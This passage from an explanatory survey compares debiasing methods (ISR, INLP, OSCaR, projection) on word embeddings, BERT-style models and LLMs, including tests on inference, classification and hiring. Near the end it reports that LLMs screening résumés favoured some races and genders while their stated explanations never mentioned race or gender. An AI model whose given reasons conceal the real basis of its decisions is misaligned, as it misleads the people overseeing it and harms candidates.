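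Aboagye and colleagues also measured the average component of the 50,000 most frequent words along the direction from "he" to "she", and it rose from 0.044 to 0.073 with ISR. They do not count the rise against ISR, because "grandma" should be close to "she". But few of the 50,000 words are gendered by definition, so words like "grandma" can hardly account for the rise. The measure may be flawed, because the average rose even more, to 0.096, with INLP, which deletes gender directions.

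### Words the method has not seen

A debiasing method has to work on words that nobody put on a list. To test this, Aboagye and colleagues compiled lists of about 100 words for each side of a concept, fitted the methods to a random half, and computed WEAT on the other half. They averaged the scores over ten such splits. For gender and career or family words, the results were:

| WEAT (0 is best) | Original | Projection | INLP | OSCaR | ISR |
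|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on the words used for fitting | 0.846 | 0.579 | 0.122 | 0.230 | 0.012 |
| Tested on held-out words | 0.908 | 0.611 | 0.184 | 0.540 | 0.373 |

ISR removed nearly 99 percent of the score on the words it was fitted to and 59 percent on held-out words. Across all eight pairs of concepts, it beat plain projection seven times on fitted words but only three times on held-out words. INLP beat ISR on six of the eight held-out tests.

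Aboagye and colleagues object that words are not random draws from a population. Each word contributes something different to a concept, so half a list may define the concept poorly, and they describe the results as noisy. That is a reasonable explanation for some of the drop, but projection and INLP used the same half-lists and lost much less. On this evidence, ISR's advantage over deletion is the information it keeps, and its near-perfect bias scores mostly apply to the words on its lists.

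### An outside test

Dawkins (2021), in *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference*, tested OSCaR and other methods on a bias they had not been designed for. Given "A person prepared a meal", a model with GloVe vectors assigned a 93 percent probability that "He prepared a meal" follows. For "She prepared a meal", it assigned 24 percent and predicted neutral, which is the right answer in both cases. The model treated male as the default and female as a detail that has to be specified.

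None of the methods fixed the model's pronoun bias. Over 1,968 sentences about a person, the original vectors gave an average probability of entailment of 88 percent for "he" and 31 percent for "she", where lower is better. OSCaR lowered these to 83 and 13 percent, which widened the gap between the pronouns. INLP closed the gap, but only by raising "she" to 87 percent, the same as "he", so the model was wrong on both. The bias was much smaller to begin with for nouns such as "man" and "woman", and OSCaR reduced it slightly.

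Dawkins also replaced the pronouns with 32 stereotyped occupations, to see whether "person" implied a doctor more readily than a nurse. The gap between stereotypically male and female occupations, measured as a distance between average probabilities, was 0.216 originally, 0.195 with OSCaR and 0.050 with INLP. INLP's gap was no larger than expected from dividing the occupations at random. This is a poor result for OSCaR, because it is meant to separate gender from occupation, and its WEAT score for occupations had fallen by 87 percent in the group's own experiments.

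INLP succeeds on occupations because a model can distinguish doctors from nurses without using gender. The pronoun test is harder because the model has to treat "she" as female without treating a person as male. Dawkins's own method, which only partly removes four gender directions, came closer to passing. It lowered the error on gendered nouns from 0.149 to 0.111 when applied to GN-GloVe vectors without their gender coordinate.

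### Concepts with two sides

All these methods depend on which words someone chooses and how they turn those words into a direction. Rathore and colleagues computed a gender direction from lists of male and female names in several ways. After projection, the WEAT score for stereotyped adjectives was 1.17 with the first principal component, 1.10 with the difference between averages and 0.95 with a linear classifier. The group has not settled on a best way to compute the direction. Rathore and colleagues found that OSCaR behaved more as intended with principal components, but Aboagye and colleagues found principal components less reliable than differences between averages and built ISR on the latter.

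A difference between averages requires a concept with two opposite sides, which pleasantness has but occupation, race and nationality do not. Aboagye and colleagues also tried a version of ISR with a single list per concept. It made the directions perpendicular, but they could not find a clear way to evaluate how much bias it removed. For nationality, they instead contrasted names common in the United States with names common in Mexico, though they do not claim that these names identify anyone's nationality.

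Gender also has more than two categories. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021), which Phillips co-authored, examined how word embeddings represent non-binary people. English Wikipedia contained "he" more than 15 million times and "she" 4.8 million times, but "xe" only 4,500 times and "ze" 7,400 times. Even these were mostly not pronouns, because "Xe" was usually the name of an organization and "ze" a Polish word. In GloVe, the nearest neighbours of "xe" were "xa", "gtx" and "xf", so a direction computed from such a vector would have nothing to do with gender.

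Separating gender from occupation would also miss the main problem. Dev and colleagues found that words such as "nonbinary" were associated with unpleasant words, but not strongly with most occupations. The WEAT score comparing them with male and female words was 0.916, and the words closest to "transman" included "dishonest" and "careless". Dev and colleagues also warned against adding "non-binary" as a third category, which their survey respondents considered harmful, and questioned whether language models should represent gender as discrete categories at all.

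Aboagye and colleagues suggest that ISR could contrast a group's words with all other words, and then separate that contrast from pleasantness. They have not tested the idea. It would require a set of words that the embedding represents well, and the embedding does not represent "xe" and "ze" well.

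## Do the corrections carry over to language models and to decisions?

By 2019, contextual models such as ELMo and BERT were replacing static embeddings, and they are harder to correct. A contextual model computes a new vector each time a word appears, so "nurse" has one vector in "The nurse lost her keys" and another in "The nurse lost his keys". The first layer works like a static embedding, but every later layer mixes in information from the rest of the sentence. If a correction removes gender from the first-layer vector of "nurse", a later layer can bring it back from "her", or from any other word that tends to appear near mentions of women in the training text.

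### Correcting the first layer

In the paper that introduced the inference probe, Dev and colleagues also tried projection on ELMo and BERT. The average probability of the correct answer, "neutral", was 0.417 with ELMo and 0.421 with BERT, not much better than the 0.387 with GloVe.

They first tried projecting the gender direction out of all three of ELMo's layers. To find that direction, they ran a million sentences through ELMo and averaged each word's vectors at each layer. One direction clearly dominated in every layer, but projecting it away raised the neutral probability only to 0.423, while removing random directions raised it to 0.428.

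Projecting only the first layer worked better, raising the neutral probability to 0.488, compared with 0.414 for random directions. The order of the steps may explain the difference. In the first experiment, ELMo computed all its layers from unaltered vectors before the projection, so the later layers had already incorporated the gender information. In the second, ELMo computed the later layers from the corrected vectors.

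First-layer projection made ELMo's scores worse for nationality and religion, although projection had helped with both on GloVe. The neutral probability for nationality fell from 0.698 to 0.624. For religion, the share of sentence pairs with a neutral probability above 0.7 fell from 52.4 to 39.1 percent. Dev and colleagues tried several other ways of finding the directions, even using the test words themselves, but none did better than unaltered ELMo. They suggested that the later layers might reintroduce these biases from context, or that the projection might damage other information.

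BERT splits rarer words into pieces ("Kosovar" becomes "ko", "sov" and "ar"), which makes it difficult to find a direction for nationality or religion. Dev and colleagues tested only gender, because "he" and "she" are each a single piece. BERT also needs fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. Projecting only at test time, after fine-tuning on unaltered vectors, lowered the neutral probability from 0.421 to 0.396. Projecting during both fine-tuning and testing raised it to 0.516, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inference.

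Removing random directions during fine-tuning and testing lowered the neutral probability to 0.338 on average, a change almost as large as the gain from removing gender. The effect is clearly not negligible, although Dev and colleagues called it that. Perhaps removing any direction does some harm, and removing gender helped even more than it seems. Another possibility is that fine-tuning runs vary a lot, which would make the gain weaker evidence that removing gender helps.

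### Rotation on RoBERTa

In the OSCaR paper, Dev and colleagues corrected the first layer of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and then fine-tuned the whole model. Aboagye and colleagues later repeated the procedure with ISR:

| RoBERTa | Original | Projection | Hard debiasing | INLP | OSCaR | ISR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral answers on the inference probe (higher is better) | 32.1% | 41.8% | 35.6% | 44.0% | 58.8% | 57.8% |
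| Correct gender entailments | 98.4% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 97.1% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Correct gender contradictions | 97.7% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 96.4% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

OSCaR beat projection by 17 percentage points on the probe, compared with less than 2 points on GloVe. ISR did no better than OSCaR, so making the two concepts exactly perpendicular seems to have mattered little here.

The other two rows weaken the original case for rotation. With GloVe, projection had damaged the model's representation of a matriarch as a woman, but with RoBERTa it did not. Dev and colleagues attribute this to the later layers, which learn from context. Fine-tuning could also change the corrected vectors. But a model that can restore the gender information removed from "matriarch" may also be able to restore the stereotype removed from "nurse".

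The choice of training data had a larger effect than any of these methods. Dev and colleagues had trained their inference models on the SNLI dataset. When they used MultiNLI, another standard dataset, the share of neutral answers fell from 32.9 to 0.2 percent with uncorrected RoBERTa and from 29.6 to 0.4 percent with GloVe. They concluded that MultiNLI contains stronger gender associations and used only SNLI for their main experiments to isolate the bias that comes from the vectors.

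Gender may not fully explain the near-zero scores. The two sentences in each pair differ by a single word, so a model that had learned to answer "entailment" whenever two sentences look alike would also score close to zero. Whichever explanation is right, the gains in the table may not hold for a model trained on other data.

### Association tests on whole sentences

Aboagye and colleagues also applied ISR to the output of language models, using the Sentence Encoder Association Test. This test puts the words from WEAT into bland sentences such as "This is a nurse" and computes the same kind of score from the sentence vectors. The table gives the average size of the score over six gender tests, ignoring its sign:

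| Average association (0 is best) | Original | SentenceDebias | INLP | ISR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.620 | 0.434 | 0.204 | 0.190 |
| ALBERT | 0.623 | 0.352 | 0.345 | 0.323 |
| RoBERTa | 0.940 | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.385 |
| GPT-2 | 0.113 | 0.251 | 0.119 | 0.138 |

SentenceDebias is linear projection applied to sentence vectors. Aboagye and colleagues took its scores and INLP's from a 2022 survey by Nicholas Meade, Elinor Poole-Dayan and Siva Reddy, which found that the success of most debiasing methods varies greatly from task to task. The table shows that results also vary between models. INLP removed two thirds of the association in BERT but only an eighth in RoBERTa. Two methods from the survey that change the training instead of the vectors increased the association in BERT. Swapping gendered words in the training text raised the score to 0.722, and increasing dropout, which randomly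 switches off parts of the network during training, raised it to 0.765.

ISR has the lowest score on three of the four models, but its lead is large only on RoBERTa. On GPT-2 it increased the association by 0.025, which Aboagye and colleagues attribute to noise in the test. If a change of that size is noise, ISR's lead of 0.014 over INLP on BERT is weak evidence that ISR works better there.

### Why clean vectors do not guarantee fair decisions

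A decision depends on more than the word vectors. Suppose an employer trains a model on past hiring decisions in which recruiters marked applicants down for career breaks. If more women than men have taken such breaks, the model will put women at a disadvantage even if its word vectors contain no information about gender. It may also infer gender from other parts of an application, such as the name of a women's college.

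Even perfect erasure would not equalize error rates. Suppose a set of biographies covers 100 women, 80 of whom are nurses, and 100 men, 20 of whom are nurses. If a classifier's answers are independent of gender and it labels 40 of the women as nurses, it must also label 40 of the men as nurses. It then finds at most half of the female nurses but may find all of the male ones.

Researchers often measure this kind of unfairness by the gap in true positive rates. For nurses, it is the difference between the share of female nurses and the share of male nurses whom the classifier recognizes as nurses. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, measured it on 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations. They trained a neural network on GloVe vectors, which they kept fixed, and averaged the gap over the occupations. They also tested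 how well a second classifier could predict gender from the network's last internal layer:

| Treatment | Average gap (0 is best) | Accuracy on occupations | Accuracy of predicting gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.091 | 81.8% | 86% |
| Deleting gendered words from the text | 0.070 | 80.4% | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 0.119 | 80.7% | 88% |
| Projecting every word | 0.103 | 81.5% | not reported |
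| Projecting every word and merging gendered pairs | 0.069 | 81.7% | 66% |

Hard debiasing made the classifier less fair. About 95 percent of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small, irregular gender components had been masking the clear gender signal from words such as "she". Hard debiasing removes only the neutral words' components, which makes that signal easier for the classifier to detect.

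Projecting every word, as Dev and Phillips do, also widened the gap, though by less. Prost and colleagues suspect that "he" and "she" remain too easy to tell apart after projection. The gap shrank when projection was combined with merging each gendered pair into a single vector, and merging alone lowered it to 0.080. OSCaR takes the opposite approach and keeps the pronouns distinct.

Dev and colleagues ran a similar test with RoBERTa's input vectors, without fine-tuning. They combined the gaps by taking the root mean square, which gives more weight to occupations with large gaps. The combined gap was 0.19 before correction, 0.18 with hard debiasing, 0.15 with projection, 0.14 with OSCaR and 0.13 with INLP, so every method left most of it. Projection helped this time, and OSCaR did not have the large lead it had on the inference probe.

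### Do scores on vectors predict unfair decisions?

Measures such as WEAT are called intrinsic because they use only the vectors. Extrinsic measures, such as the gap in true positive rates, use the output of a finished system. If intrinsic scores predicted extrinsic ones, developers could check an embedding once and then use it anywhere.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared WEAT with two measures of bias in applications, across several tasks and languages. Equality of opportunity requires equal true positive rates for each group, and predictive parity requires the system's positive predictions to be correct equally often for each group. WEAT correlated positively with these measures only in very restricted settings, and in many cases the correlation was negative or absent. They advised against relying on WEAT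 to measure bias in models.

Part of the problem is that the measures often concern different biases. A WEAT score for career and family words need not predict how a program handles occupations such as plumber. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with WEAT word lists drawn from the extrinsic tests. The correlations were moderate to high for WinoBias, which tests whether a program matches pronouns to occupations by stereotype, but there was still little or no correlation for hate speech detection.

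*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar dependence on data in language models. One intrinsic measure correlated strongly with extrinsic measures when both used the same dataset. When the researchers computed it on WinoBias instead, it accounted for only 2.5 percent of the variation in the extrinsic measure. An intrinsic score can therefore be informative about a particular decision if it uses the same words and data, but a good score on a standard word list is not evidence that a hiring system is fair.

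Aboagye and colleagues similarly warn that, although ISR brings WEAT scores close to zero, "this complete elimination of measured bias may not transfer to other applications". They point out that other training data and algorithmic choices can introduce bias into the final system.

### Editing large language models

In *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025) applied the same geometry to much larger models, including LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They took each biography's vector from the model's last layer, removed gender from it and trained a classifier on the resulting vectors to predict the person's profession. Their basic method removes the directions that covary most with the attribute. With two groups and centred data, the only such direction is the difference between the groups' averages, so the method is the same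 as the mean projection that Haghighatkhah and colleagues used on static vectors.

For English biographies, the corrections hardly changed the gap in true positive rates, which was 13.7 points originally, 13.9 after INLP, 13.3 after SentenceDebias and 13.0 after the basic method. The basic method lowered the gap more in German, from 26.8 to 21.6 points, and in French, from 25.0 to 19.3, but only when the direction came from the same language. With a direction computed from English biographies, the gap was 27.0 points in German and 25.1 in French.

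Shao and colleagues therefore proposed computing directions from several languages together as well as from each one separately, and removing them in turn. With LLaMA, this worked no better on the biographies than using the target language alone. With multilingual BERT, the results on a set of tweets labelled for hate speech were erratic. The gap between men and women in Polish fell from 11.6 points to zero, but the gap between white and non-white authors in Portuguese rose from 1.0 to 12.3. The Portuguese test set had at most about 200 tweets, so its figures are unreliable.

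They also tried to predict whether users of a programming forum would find a post helpful, without favouring high-reputation authors. For Portuguese posts, the new method cut LLaMA's gap from 22.4 to 8.8 points, but accuracy fell from 82.6 to 64.3 percent. Upvotes defined which posts counted as helpful and also determine most of a user's reputation, so removing reputation removed much of the information useful for predicting helpfulness.

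Removing a direction can also improve accuracy if the direction was misleading the model. For example, a classifier may mistake a land bird for a water bird because there is water in the background. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) addresses such errors in classifiers that receive no training on their task. Its method uses a language model to identify misleading and useful features, then projects away the misleading ones and amplifies the useful ones. Across nine image and text datasets, accuracy for the worst-served group rose by 15.98 percent on average.

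### An experiment on hiring

The most encouraging result for decisions comes from Karvonen and Marks (2025), *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave language models real résumés from the information technology sector, changed only the names to suggest a different race or gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

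These instructions worked in a simple version of the task, where the open models' interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, differences of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were affected too. The models' explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for résumés where changing the name had changed the decision.

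To correct the open models, Karvonen and Marks computed one direction for race and one for gender from a separate set of artificial examples. Each direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations, which are the vectors inside the model, with each coordinate divided by its standard deviation. They scaled the result to a unit vector u and changed every activation h to

h' = h − (h·u − b)u

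where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. With b = 0, this would be Dev and Phillips's projection. If the averages lie at 5 and 3, projection would move every activation to 0, far from both groups, while this edit moves it to 4. The choice matters in practice: setting the component to zero left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. ISR's centring step has a similar purpose, since it also places the correction near the data instead of at the origin.

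Karvonen and Marks made the edit at every layer and every word position, so if a layer rebuilt the component along u, the next edit would remove it again. The projection on all of ELMo's layers lacked this safeguard because it came after ELMo had finished its computation.

The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in the alumni network of a college such as Morehouse, which is historically Black. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2, and 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma-3 models.

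Karvonen and Marks had reason to check whether the directions would work outside the examples used to find them. They cite an earlier 2025 study in which Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan erased race-related information from two smaller models. The erasure reduced bias by about half but generalized poorly to prompts with different wording.

The hiring test is easier in one respect than Shao and colleagues' test on biographies. When two résumés differ only in the name, blocking the signal from the name is enough to make the model treat the candidates alike. Men's and women's biographies also differ in content, and Shao and colleagues trained a new classifier that could learn from those differences. Karvonen and Marks also had no record of which candidates deserved an interview, so they could measure whether the models treated matched candidates alike, but not whether the models rejected qualified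 women and qualified men equally often.
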